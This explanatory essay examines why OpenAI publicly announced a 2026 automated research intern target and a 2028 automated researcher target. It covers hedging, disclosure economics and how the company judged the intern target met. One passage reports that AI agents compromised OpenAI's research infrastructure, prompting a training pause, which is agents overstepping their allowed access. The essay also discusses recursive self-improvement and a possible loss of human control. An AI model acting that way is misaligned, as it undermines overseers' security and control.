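# Why AI Developers Publicly Announce Capability Targets They May Miss

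## What OpenAI announced in October 2025 and what kind of statement it was

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies sometimes announce capability targets, which are stated aims to have an AI system that can do a specific kind of work by a specific date. They often warn that they may miss these targets. A capability target differs from a product announcement because the company may never sell the system, and from a prediction because the company is trying to make it come true. Rival companies, investors, researchers and governments all pay attention to these targets, but they don't all interpret them the same way.

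The best-known case comes from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. OpenAI is a frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In October 2025, it announced that it aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

### The livestream of 28 October 2025

OpenAI (2025) made the announcement in an hour-long livestream on 28 October, the same day it completed a corporate restructuring (Taylor, 2025). Sam Altman, the chief executive, opened by promising unusual openness about research goals, infrastructure and products, saying the company thought it "very much in the public interest" to cover all of this.

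Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, then said that by September 2026, eleven months away, OpenAI planned to have AI research interns that could "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" if given a great deal of computing power. By March 2028, twenty-nine months away, it hoped to have a system that could deliver larger research projects autonomously, which Pachocki described as a fully automated AI researcher. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* presented this as the company's first official timeline for AI research.

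In a written summary posted on X afterwards, Altman said the intern would run on "hundreds of thousands of GPUs", the chips that do most of the calculation in modern AI. A few minutes before giving the dates, Pachocki had explained why a system might use so much computing power. Models do better when they work on a problem for longer, and he thought people should be willing to use entire data centres for problems that really matter, such as a scientific breakthrough. Altman did not specify whether the chips would run one system for a long time or thousands of copies at once, which would be very different kinds of intern.

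Both speakers hedged by admitting in advance that OpenAI might miss its goals, which makes a miss less damaging. Pachocki hedged about timing, saying that OpenAI currently planned and organised its work around these dates but that they might be quite wrong. Altman went further, writing in the post, "We may totally fail at this goal", which allows for never reaching it. On the livestream he also said that OpenAI had set goals before and "missed them miserably", without naming any of them. Neither speaker gave a probability for either date.

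Other remarks in the same hour were much more confident than these hedges. Pachocki called the intern "quite close". Altman, taking questions, said that the September 2026 goal gave the company "a realistic shot" at a tremendously important step forward. He also argued that OpenAI would need far more data centres if Pachocki's research came to fruition, "which we think it will".

### What it means to automate AI research

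Much of AI research is laborious engineering. *Research acceleration* (2026), the post in which OpenAI declared the intern target met, describes the work as a series of steps. Researchers think of a way to improve a model, write tests of whether it works, build the software to try it at scale, look for bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and add whatever succeeds to the next big training run. A failure at any step can delay the whole process. Using a scheme borrowed from the research group Epoch AI, the post divides the work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing the results, and communicating them.

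An automated research intern takes over pieces of that chain. OpenAI defines it as a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. A person still decides what is worth trying and assigns the tasks. Pachocki said in October 2025 that the models of the time could handle tasks that take people about five hours, and cited their results at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. Contest problems have clear right answers, which research tasks often lack, so going from five hours to several days was probably a bigger step than it appears. An automated AI researcher would take on the whole project and would have to settle many of the questions that an intern's supervisor settles.

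This goal differs from an ordinary product goal because AI research produces better AI. A faster phone doesn't help its maker design the next one much faster, but a good automated researcher can work on its successor, which may then arrive sooner and be better at AI research. This process, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems, is called recursive self-improvement (RSI).

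The process need not accelerate indefinitely. Suppose that writing code takes up half of a researcher's week, and that AI reduces this time to nothing. The research then goes only twice as fast, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. OpenAI made much the same point in 2026, saying that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck, and that computing power is also a limit. This is one reason why the gap between the intern and the researcher matters so much. An intern speeds up the steps that people can specify and hand over, while a researcher, if it worked as Pachocki described, would start on the steps that remain.

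OpenAI justifies going ahead by arguing that automated research could make advanced AI cheaper for everyone and could also help with safety problems, including alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually intend. Some of the reasons for worry also come from OpenAI. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, warns that a major acceleration of AI research could produce new capabilities and new risks, including a loss of human control over the system, faster than the company's oversight could catch them. On the livestream, Altman said he could imagine the whole world wanting to study the matter together before AI reached recursive self-improvement.

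These worries had grown by September 2026, when the intern was due. OpenAI wrote that month that "we do not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full RSI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that Pachocki was now calling for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. It would be odd for a chief scientist to ask for this if the industry were building an ordinary product.

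### A dated target in place of AGI

The most direct explanation for OpenAI's wording came in the question session, when someone asked when AGI would happen. AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly means an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. The term is a problem because its meaning is imprecise.

Pachocki answered that people will probably look back on the present years as the period of transition. OpenAI no longer imagined AGI as arriving at a single point in time. Beating people at chess, beating them at Go, holding a conversation and solving mathematics problems had each in turn seemed an obvious milestone on the way to AGI. Pachocki now used such milestones to estimate roughly how many years remained, and noted that the milestones were getting closer together.

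Altman called the term AGI "hugely overloaded". He thought it more useful to state the goal of a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 "and define what that means" than to look for a definition of AGI that would satisfy everyone.

OpenAI had good reason to be tired of the word "AGI". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traced it through the company's documents. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves plenty of room to argue about "most". But OpenAI had signed an agreement under which Microsoft, its largest commercial partner, would lose certain rights once AGI arrived, and a contract needs a more precise definition. According to press reports from December 2024, the two companies had agreed that AGI would exist once OpenAI had systems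 able to generate about $100 billion in profits, which is a measurable threshold but a strange definition of intelligence.

The test changed again on the day of the livestream. OpenAI (2025) announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would continue its revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft until the panel did so, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. (In April 2026 the companies made the payments independent of technological progress, which Willison took to be the end of the AGI clause.) So in October 2025 AGI was both a vague idea and a contractual trigger. Giving a date for an automated AI researcher avoided the awkward questions about the contract that a public date for AGI might have raised.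 Altman did not offer this as a reason, and it may have played no part.

Altman's argument is sound up to a point. "A research intern by September 2026" describes a narrower kind of work than AGI does, and anyone can ask in September 2026 whether OpenAI met the goal. But human interns range from people who tidy spreadsheets to people who write good papers, and the livestream included no test, pass mark or judge. OpenAI left most of the work of defining the goal for later, although this was the harder half of Altman's proposal. It had just accepted an outside panel for AGI, a term it found too muddled to be useful, but it named no outside judge for the clearer intern goal and relied on its own measurements in September 2026.

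### Six kinds of statement

AI companies make several kinds of statement about the future, often within a few minutes of each other, and listeners can easily mistake one for another. The table lists six. The capability threshold example comes from the *Preparedness Framework*, and the other five come from the livestream.

| Kind of statement | What the speaker conveys | Example | What counts as failure |
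|---|---|---|---|
| Capability target | An aim to have a system able to do a named kind of work by a named date | An automated research intern by September 2026 | The date passes and the system does not exist |
| Forecast | What the speaker expects to happen, whether or not the speaker is trying to bring it about | Superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than people in many important respects, is possibly less than a decade away | Events turn out otherwise |
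| Commitment | A promise to act or refrain from acting | OpenAI's obligations to pay for about 30 gigawatts of computing infrastructure | The speaker breaks the promise |
| Capability threshold | A level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a system reaches it | At "fully automated AI R&D", OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards | The system reaches the level and the company carries on without the safeguards |
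| Product pre-announcement | Customers will be able to use something by a certain time | An "adult mode" for ChatGPT in December 2025 | Customers do not get it |
| Progress report | What the speaker has already observed or measured | Current models can do tasks that take people about five hours | The observation is wrong |

Altman distinguished commitments from aspirations and plans. He said OpenAI had committed to about $1.4 trillion of infrastructure spending. It also had an "aspiration" to build a gigawatt of new capacity every week, but he said "we're not committing" to that. Asked about GPT-4o, an older model with devoted users, he said the company had no plans to retire it but would not promise to keep it forever.

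The statement about research automation is harder to classify because it is both a target and a forecast. Pachocki described a target when he spoke of "internal goals" and of dates the company plans and organises around. Altman made a forecast, though a weak one, when he said "we think it is plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level assistant by September 2026. A target and a forecast of success don't always go together. A company can honestly aim for something it believes it has a one-in-three chance of reaching, and an outsider with no part in the work can honestly forecast that the company will succeed. It is therefore consistent to say "We are aiming for this and may totally fail."

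A listener cannot tell from the October statement how likely OpenAI thought success was. "Plausible" fits a 20% chance as well as an 80% chance, so neither hitting nor missing the target would have shown Altman's judgement to be wrong. The statement set a fairly clear target, apart from the missing definition of an intern, but it had very little content as a forecast. The more confident remarks around it conveyed optimism more than a specific probability.

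OpenAI also soon dropped the hedges. At an event for members of the company's online forum that same week, two executives explained the restructuring (OpenAI, 2025). Joshua Achiam, the head of mission alignment, said "we expect to build an AI researcher" and then discussed the diseases it might help cure. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said that a research company has to operate "on a path of discovery and surprise" and may be working on something different three months later. If Kwon was right, a target date twenty-nine months away mainly serves to organise people and computers, and Achiam's "expect" was too strong.

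Journalists described the statement in different ways. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported it the next day as Pachocki's "very specific prediction". In July 2026 the outlet recalled that Altman had said he "believed" the company would have such an AI by September. Both reports presented the statement as a forecast and left out the hedges. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* presented the target as a product launch. Its writer understood Altman to mean that OpenAI would provide research interns to the wider population in 2026, and pictured a ChatGPT that could read a paper and highlight what was new in it. But Pachocki had spoken of accelerating OpenAI's own researchers, and neither speaker said that the public would get the intern. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* accurately called the target a "goal".

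Capability targets and capability thresholds may be the hardest pair to tell apart, because OpenAI treats similar abilities as a goal in one and a reason for precautions in the other. The *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) described in May 2026 as still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks, sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. This is close to the intern described in OpenAI's target, though if anything more senior. Once a model reaches this threshold, OpenAI must have stronger security in place.

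The Critical threshold is full automation of AI research and development. A model can reach it either by being a superhuman research scientist or by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its model o1 to o3, and its example of the faster pace is about four weeks. Once a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

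An automated AI researcher would not necessarily reach that threshold, since it could deliver whole projects without being superhuman or speeding up the company fivefold. But the two overlap considerably. On the livestream Pachocki spoke of a "fully automated AI researcher", and the policy refers to "fully automated AI R&D". OpenAI has therefore set a target date for a capability close to the level at which its own rules may require it to stop. This is consistent if the safeguards are ready in time, but a reader who knows only the target won't know that the stopping rule exists.

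*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the stopping rule's threshold comes too late, because about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before the fivefold test is met, and that nobody can measure it, because OpenAI has not defined a "generational improvement" or said how many months "several" is. OpenAI also certifies the result itself, and in its safety report on the model GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked risk with no outside evaluators. The paper proposes a numerical threshold instead, under which OpenAI would halt once its models could complete, about half the time, tasks that take people two months, as measured by the method of the evaluation group METR and checked by an independent body. Some of the same objections apply to the intern target, because the livestream left a key term undefined and named no outside judge.

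## Why a company would announce a target it may miss

OpenAI could have given its researchers the same two dates in private, and few outsiders would have noticed a miss. It risked embarrassment by announcing them. Four benefits might make up for that risk: informing the public, directing staff, attracting recruits, and shaping what other people expect of the company. A company can want all four at once, and its executives may disagree about which matters most.

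### The evidence for each motive

OpenAI says it wants to inform the public. Altman appealed to the public interest when he opened the October 2025 livestream, and the company made the argument more fully in September 2026. It wrote that democratic control of AGI depends on an informed public debate, so people need to understand where frontier AI is heading. It also hoped to encourage other companies to disclose their progress, and argued for a rule requiring all of them, including OpenAI, to track progress towards RSI publicly.

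A company with purely selfish motives would say much the same, so this is weak evidence. The embarrassing news in the post is stronger evidence. OpenAI reported that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and that it had paused some training for two weeks while it tightened its controls. A company that only wanted to impress people would probably have left that out, unless it expected the news to emerge anyway. But OpenAI published this almost a year after announcing the target. The original announcement gave dates without a test or a probability, and anyone hoping to prepare for automated research would have wanted both.

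There is better evidence that the target directs staff. On OpenAI's livestream, Altman called the two goals "the core thrust of our research program". Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, reported that the automated researcher had become the company's "North Star" for the next few years, combining its work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Altman also said that OpenAI develops many pieces separately and has something impressive only when it combines them. Teams that work this way need to know roughly when the others will finish, and a shared date helps.

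The argument that a public target helps a company recruit rests mostly on common sense. Researchers choosing between employers want to know what they would be working on, and a date suggests that the company takes the project seriously. The promise of a lot of computing power probably helps too. But some researchers may not want to spend two years building a system that could replace them. Altman did not mention recruiting when he gave his reasons for sharing the goals. Finding out whether the goals attracted anyone would require asking the people who joined OpenAI and the people who turned it down.

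Altman came close to admitting that he wanted to shape expectations. Asked how far OpenAI's internal models were ahead of its released ones, he said that part of the goal that day was to tell people the company had many of the pieces for a big step forward. He also denied that it was secretly "sitting on this giant thing". So he wanted listeners to expect a large advance within a year, but not to think it had already happened. Investors were an obvious audience, given how much OpenAI planned to spend on data centres.

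### Whether ambitious goals work

A target helps to direct staff only if people work better towards an ambitious date. The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham studied this question for decades, and their main finding is that specific, difficult goals improve performance. Mento, Steel and Karren summarise the early evidence. In a 1981 review by Locke, Latham and two colleagues, 84% of the studies supported the claim that harder goals improve performance, and 96% supported the same claim for goals that are both specific and hard. Another review found that goal setting increased output in 21 of 22 field studies.

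Most of the tasks behind this finding had a clear structure, which AI research often lacks. The evidence is much worse for "stretch goals", management researchers' term for goals that seem impossible when they are set. *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance* (Gary, Yang and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments in which participants managed a simulated start-up with either a moderate goal or a stretch goal. About 80% of those with stretch goals missed them. A few did better than they would have with a moderate goal, but many abandoned the stretch goal and either chose a lower one or just tried to avoid bankruptcy. On average, stretch goals did not improve performance, and they made results more uneven. Gary and colleagues also point out that the famous success stories prove little, because advocates pick them after the fact.

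*The paradox of stretch goals* (Sitkin, See and colleagues, 2011) argues that these goals appeal most to the organisations least able to bear the risk. A later review, *Stretch goals have enduring appeal, but are the right organisations using them?* (See, Miller and Sitkin, 2023), concludes that a stretch goal helps only when an organisation has both strong recent performance and spare resources. OpenAI had performed well by October 2025. It had a lot of money and hardware but also enormous spending commitments, so it is harder to say whether it had spare resources. The intern target may not have been a stretch goal, since Pachocki called it "quite close". The March 2028 target looks more like one.

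None of this research explains why a company would tell the public. A company can set a hard goal just as well in an internal memo. Publicity might help if it stops managers from quietly switching to an easier goal, which many participants in the experiments did. But that only works if the public knows what counts as success, and a hedge gives managers an excuse in advance.

### Why silence can look like bad news

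Economists have a more general argument for why companies voluntarily reveal information. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a seller of boxed apples. A box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and buyers cannot count them before paying. The seller knows the number and may say as little as they like, but cannot lie. If the seller says the box holds at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty.

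The argument also works from the top down. A seller with 100 apples says so. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most 99, so a seller with 99 also speaks up to avoid being mistaken for one with fewer. The same reasoning applies to 98, and so on, until only a seller with an empty box has nothing to gain by speaking. Economists call this process unravelling.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesperson who can conceal any of several pieces of data about a product but cannot misreport them. The buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", assuming that the salesperson withholds only very unfavourable information, so the salesperson does best by disclosing everything. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesperson then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the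 worst one reported. A livestream is a bit like this, because a company can fit only some of what it knows into an hour.

Suppose outsiders believe every frontier developer has some idea of how soon its systems could do research. If one company gives a date and another says nothing, customers and potential recruits may conclude that the silent company is far behind. A company with fairly good news therefore has a reason to announce it, even if it would have preferred that no company did.

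Real people are less suspicious than the buyers in these models. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment in which one player had private information and could choose whether to disclose it to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were not sceptical enough about silence, at least without repeated feedback. A company that is far behind can therefore probably stay silent for a while without arousing much suspicion.

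### Why companies still keep things back

Unravelling also requires disclosure to be free, which it often isn't. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines *proprietary information* as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of a company's cash flows. A new training method is an example, since competitors could copy it.

The accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia added this cost to the theory in 1983. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) sets out his model, in which a manager receives private information about an asset's value and decides whether to publish it. Publishing reduces the asset's value by a fixed amount, so the manager publishes only news good enough to make up for the loss. The higher the cost, the better the news has to be. If the cost is zero, the manager always publishes, as in Grossman's and Milgrom's models.

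Suppose that labelling one of Grossman's boxes of apples costs the seller the price of ten apples, and that a box is equally likely to hold any number from 0 to 100. Sellers with more than 20 apples now label their boxes and the others don't. Buyers expect an unlabelled box to hold ten apples, so a seller with exactly 20 earns the price of ten apples with or without a label. If labelling cost as much as 20 apples, the cut-off would rise to 40.

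Silence is now ambiguous, because the manager may have bad news or good news that is not good enough to justify the cost of publishing it. An AI company that says nothing about automating research could be far behind, or it could be doing well and hiding its plans from rivals.

Disclosing a capability target does a company little harm by this standard, because competitors learn what it plans to build and roughly when, but not how. OpenAI did not explain in its livestream how to train an intern. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would balance further openness against the need to protect "security and proprietary information".

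### What listeners can learn from talk they cannot check

Grossman's argument depends on buyers being able to check the seller's statement easily afterwards, as they can by counting the apples in a box. But in October 2025 nobody could check what OpenAI would have in September 2026, and even OpenAI did not know. Grossman also mentions a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which a patient cannot easily verify because "best" is too vague. "Research intern" is also somewhat vague, though less so than "best".

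*Cheap talk models* (2025), a set of Duke University lecture notes, discusses a related case, managers' earnings forecasts. US law gives companies some protection when their forecasts turn out wrong, so a manager may face little penalty for a misleading forecast, and a model in which nobody can lie may not fit. The notes therefore consider the opposite extreme, cheap talk, in which speakers can make statements without penalty and listeners cannot check them at the time.

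Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that cheap talk can carry some information. In their model, a speaker with private information chooses a message, and a listener then chooses an action that affects them both. The speaker reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The more similar the speaker's and listener's interests are, the more the listener can learn.

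To see why the ranges appear, suppose that a company knows its chance of hitting a target, that every chance from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and that the company wants listeners to believe its chance is 10 percentage points higher than it is. Exact numbers don't work, because if listeners believed them, a company with a 40% chance would say 50%, and listeners who understood this would stop believing them. But the company can use two vague words, "unlikely" for chances below 30% and "plausible" for chances above it. Listeners take "unlikely" to mean about 15% and "plausible" to mean about 65%, the middle of each range. A company with a 10% chance wants listeners to believe 20%, which is closer to 15% than to 65%, so it honestly says "unlikely". A company with a 50% chance wants them to believe 60%, which is closer to 65%, so it honestly says "plausible". At exactly 30%, the company wants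 them to believe 40%, which is halfway between the two estimates, so either word works equally well.

With a 10-point bias, the company can credibly use at most two different words. If it wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, listeners would learn nothing from its choice of word. This may be why executives use words like "plausible" even when they have a number in mind, although Altman may not have had one.

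Some listeners can therefore learn more than others from the same sentence. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, a speaker can reveal everything to a listener who wants the same thing, but talk conveys no information when their interests are directly opposed. OpenAI's researchers share more of its interests than a potential investor does, so they had more reason to believe the dates.

Companies can exaggerate in most real announcements, but they usually face some penalty for it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) finds that speakers in this position almost always exaggerate. Listeners know this and adjust for it, so they are not fooled on average. But the speaker has to keep exaggerating, because listeners would also discount an honest statement and believe something worse than the truth. The smaller the penalty for misstating the facts, the more speakers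 exaggerate and the harder it is to tell a strong company from a fairly strong one. If hedging reduces the penalty for an overoptimistic target, listeners should expect more overoptimistic targets.

### What a hedge changes

Suppose, using invented numbers, that announcing a target immediately brings a company 2 units of benefit, perhaps in attention or morale. If it announces without a hedge, hitting the target adds 3 units and missing it subtracts 10. With a chance of success *p*, the expected gain is 2 + 3*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 13*p* − 8. Announcing is therefore worthwhile only if *p* is greater than 8/13, or about 62%.

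Now suppose the company adds, "We may totally fail." A hit earns slightly less credit and adds only 2 units, but a miss subtracts only 3. The expected gain is 2 + 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 1, so announcing is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 20%. The table compares the two cases for a large group of companies whose chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

| | Without a hedge | With a hedge |
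|---|---|---|
| Chance of success above which announcing pays | 62% | 20% |
| Share of companies that announce | 38% | 80% |
| Average chance of success among companies that announce | 81% | 60% |
| Average chance of success among companies that stay silent | 31% | 10% |

When companies can hedge their targets, more of them announce one, but each announcement is less informative. Most companies then make announcements, including some that will probably fail, whereas without hedging only the few that will probably succeed would do so. Silence also looks worse, because a company that won't announce even a hedged target must have very poor prospects.

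The example assumes that either all companies hedge or none do. If each company could choose, those with a chance of success above 87.5% would do better without the hedge, and those between 20% and 87.5% would do better with it. Hedging would then signal a lower chance of success, and the average chance among companies that hedged would fall to about 54%. By this logic, Altman's hedge suggests only that OpenAI was less than 87.5% sure of success.

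The example also assumes that a hedged announcement brings the same immediate benefit of 2 units as an unhedged one. Listeners who understood the table would be less impressed by a hedged announcement. If they cut its immediate benefit to 1 unit, hedged announcements would benefit only companies with more than a 40% chance of meeting the target, and the average chance among companies that announced would rise to 70%. Sceptical listeners can therefore undo part of the damage, although the experiment by Jin and colleagues suggests that people may not be sceptical enough without practice.

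### Whether a hedged target can be wrong

Someone might object that a hedged target cannot be wrong. If a company says it aims to build something and may totally fail, both success and failure are consistent with what it said. On this view, the company gets publicity without claiming anything.

This is mostly right about the forecast inside the announcement, since Altman's "plausible" fits either outcome. But either OpenAI will have a system that can do the work of a research intern in September 2026, or it will have missed its target. The hedge from the previous October only reduces the blame for a miss. If a company missed nine hedged targets out of ten, listeners would learn to ignore the next one, even though none of the announcements was false.

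This reply only works if the target has both a date and a criterion, because a company that defines success after the deadline can choose a definition it already meets. OpenAI's announcement had a clear date but only a rough criterion, so the objection is partly right about this target. But the problem comes more from the loose criterion than from the hedge. A hedged target with a precise criterion, such as "We may totally fail to build a system that completes 80% of these hundred tasks by September," would be easy to check.

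### Motives that outsiders cannot tell apart

OpenAI probably did not announce the goal only to direct its staff, because it could have done most of that in private. It is much harder to tell which outward-looking motive mattered. Whether a company wanted to inform the public or raise expectations, it would announce an important goal with a date, on a day when many people were watching. OpenAI chose the day of its restructuring, which fits either motive. The hedge doesn't help to separate them, because a company could add it either to be accurate or to limit the damage from a miss. Recruiting is just as hard to isolate, since anything that makes a company look likely to succeed will appeal to both researchers and investors.

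The way a company handles a delay would reveal more about its motives. A company that mainly wanted to inform people would tell them early if a date was slipping and would welcome outside judgment of the result, while one that mainly wanted to impress them would be tempted to say nothing or loosen the definition. The intern target can't provide this test because OpenAI says it met the target. Internal forecasts from October 2025 would also help. If OpenAI's managers privately thought the intern had a 30% chance of arriving on time, then Pachocki's "quite close" was meant to raise expectations. If they thought the chance was 80%, he was probably just telling people what he believed.

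## How OpenAI judged that it had met its September 2026 target

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it now had an automated research intern. It supported this with statistics on how its researchers use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software for a person. OpenAI had given no test for an intern in its October 2025 livestream, and by September 2026 there were several descriptions of one. Whether OpenAI met the target depends on which description one uses.

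### How the wording changed

OpenAI described its targets in public at least twice between the livestream and the deadline. In March 2026, Pachocki discussed both targets with Heaven for MIT Technology Review. In June, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) set out the company's plans and mentioned only the later target.

| Date | Research intern, due September 2026 | Automated researcher, due March 2028 |
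|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Could "meaningfully accelerate our researchers"; runs on hundreds of thousands of GPUs | "Fully automated"; delivers larger research projects autonomously |
| March 2026 | Takes on a few specific research problems "by itself"; handles tasks that would take a person a few days | A system of many agents, for problems too large or complex for people |
| June 2026 | No mention | AI systems "may" do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research "in tandem" with its staff |
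| September 2026 | Does well-defined tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Works "under human supervision" on deep learning and alignment |

The change from "by itself" to "under human direction" is weaker evidence of a lowered target than it seems. "By itself" was Heaven's summary. Pachocki's own words described a system "that you can delegate tasks" to, which assumes that somebody delegates them, and he also said that people should stay in charge and set the goals. The Decoder reported that in the interview Pachocki said he would not yet let AI tools "take the reins and design the whole thing". The two phrases are compatible, since a supervisor can choose the task and then leave the intern alone. But "under human direction" also covers an intern whose supervisor has to step in every hour, so a weaker system can meet the September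 wording.

OpenAI did keep one part of the definition fixed, the length of the tasks. In March, six months before the deadline, Pachocki mentioned tasks that would take a person "a few days." OpenAI used the same length in September, so it didn't choose that length after seeing how its agents had done over the summer.

The definition no longer included the effect on research speed. In October 2025, Pachocki had said that the interns would accelerate OpenAI's researchers. A system can do well-defined tasks without accelerating anyone, for example if checking its work takes researchers as long as doing the task themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that its findings fit the impression "many of us have internally" that agents are meaningfully speeding up research. This repeated the October 2025 claim, but OpenAI supported it with an impression rather than a measurement.

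OpenAI also didn't mention the hundreds of thousands of GPUs in September. AI Productivity, a small trade site, had still listed them as part of the target after the March interview, but Altman may have meant only to describe how much computing power the intern would get. Readers of the September post can't tell whether OpenAI managed with far fewer GPUs, which would be better than it had planned, or whether the intern needs that many to do a few days of junior work, which would make it very expensive.

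OpenAI loosened the March 2028 target more than the intern target. In June, Altman and Pachocki described an "internal belief" that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by then. This hedged forecast could come true even if people still did most of the research. By September, OpenAI was again describing an automated researcher, but one that would work under supervision. Supervision doesn't necessarily mean a less capable system, because OpenAI might keep a person in charge for safety even if the system could work alone. Still, anyone judging the target in March 2028, including OpenAI, will have several descriptions to choose from.

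### Agent runtime and spending

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where a workday means eight hours. This ratio got more attention than any other number. Before June, it had been below 1.

Since 3.1 workdays is about 25 hours, researchers would reach the same figure if each left one agent running day and night. Tunguz (2026) makes this point in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*

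Runtime also doesn't measure how much useful work the agents do. An agent that makes no progress for eight hours adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours fixing a serious bug. If OpenAI made its agents twice as fast and gave them the same work, the total would halve even though the agents had improved.

Some reports treated runtime as output anyway. *OpenAI's Automated AI Researcher*, a post on the blog of the software vendor MindStudio, presented the figure as a tripling of human capacity. Jungco (2026) noted in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that the figure may sound like three additional researchers. OpenAI encouraged this reading by calling the figure "agent-workdays of effort", a phrase it repeated in a post about what businesses can do with its models.

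In mid-August, the median researcher also used more than $600 of agent computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000, or about $2.5 million a year. This is good evidence that OpenAI thinks agents are worth a lot of computing power that it could have used for something else. But the figures don't show how much research the agents do, because a wasteful agent costs more than an efficient one for the same work. The more than tenfold gap between the two figures also suggests that a minority of researchers use most of the intern's time.

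At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per GPU per hour, $600 pays for ten GPUs for a day, so it would take ten thousand median researchers to keep Altman's 100,000 GPUs busy. But heavy users spend far more than the median, and this rough calculation leaves out the GPUs that run the experiments agents launch, so total GPU use could be much higher. OpenAI didn't publish the total.

OpenAI also reported that more researchers now have four or more agents running at the same time. It includes agents started by other agents, so a researcher who launches one agent that launches three helpers counts as having four.

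### More experiments and more code

OpenAI's researchers are also writing code faster and running more experiments. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. This number measures research more directly than runtime does, because researchers use experiments to test ideas. But OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown a lot since 2025, which would allow more experiments even without agents. The count also doesn't separate important experiments from trivial ones.

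A count of experiments can reach a record while some of the most important work is on hold, as happened in August. OpenAI had paused some training in late July after the security incident, and on 7 August it moved work on Astra, its newest model, into more secure environments because the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59%. Allocation to other models rose enough to make up about 85% of the loss, apparently because researchers whose work on the best model was restricted found other things to run.

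Even a real speed-up in coding and experiments would speed up research as a whole by less. Suppose agents make 60% of a researcher's work four times as fast and don't affect the other 40%. A project that used to take 100 hours would then take 55, with 15 for the accelerated part and 40 for the rest, so it would go only 1.8 times as fast. The work that agents can't help with would grow from 40% of the researcher's time to 73%, which is the bottleneck that OpenAI warned about.

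This example may understate the gain, because it assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. When code takes less effort to write, they may try things they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, examined a report by Anthropic, the rival frontier developer that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's staff had merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. This doesn't mean that research increased as much as code did, but Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output under all the standard economic models considered. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful if agents write long-winded code. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

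### What the agents do and how often they succeed

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's scheme. In January 2026, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, and technical help and monitoring of training runs had grown notably. High-level planning was still a very small share. This fits OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities, and it suggests that the system works at the level of an intern, not yet a researcher.

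But OpenAI measured these shares in tokens, the small pieces of text that language models produce, and a decision takes far fewer tokens than a program. If an agent wrote one paragraph that changed a team's plans and then 10,000 lines of code, planning would look negligible.

Some of the most convincing evidence that agents are replacing human work is anecdotal. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal help channel also declined, and OpenAI doesn't believe the questions moved to another channel run by people. Agents seem to have taken over help that colleagues used to give, although this help is technical support, not research.

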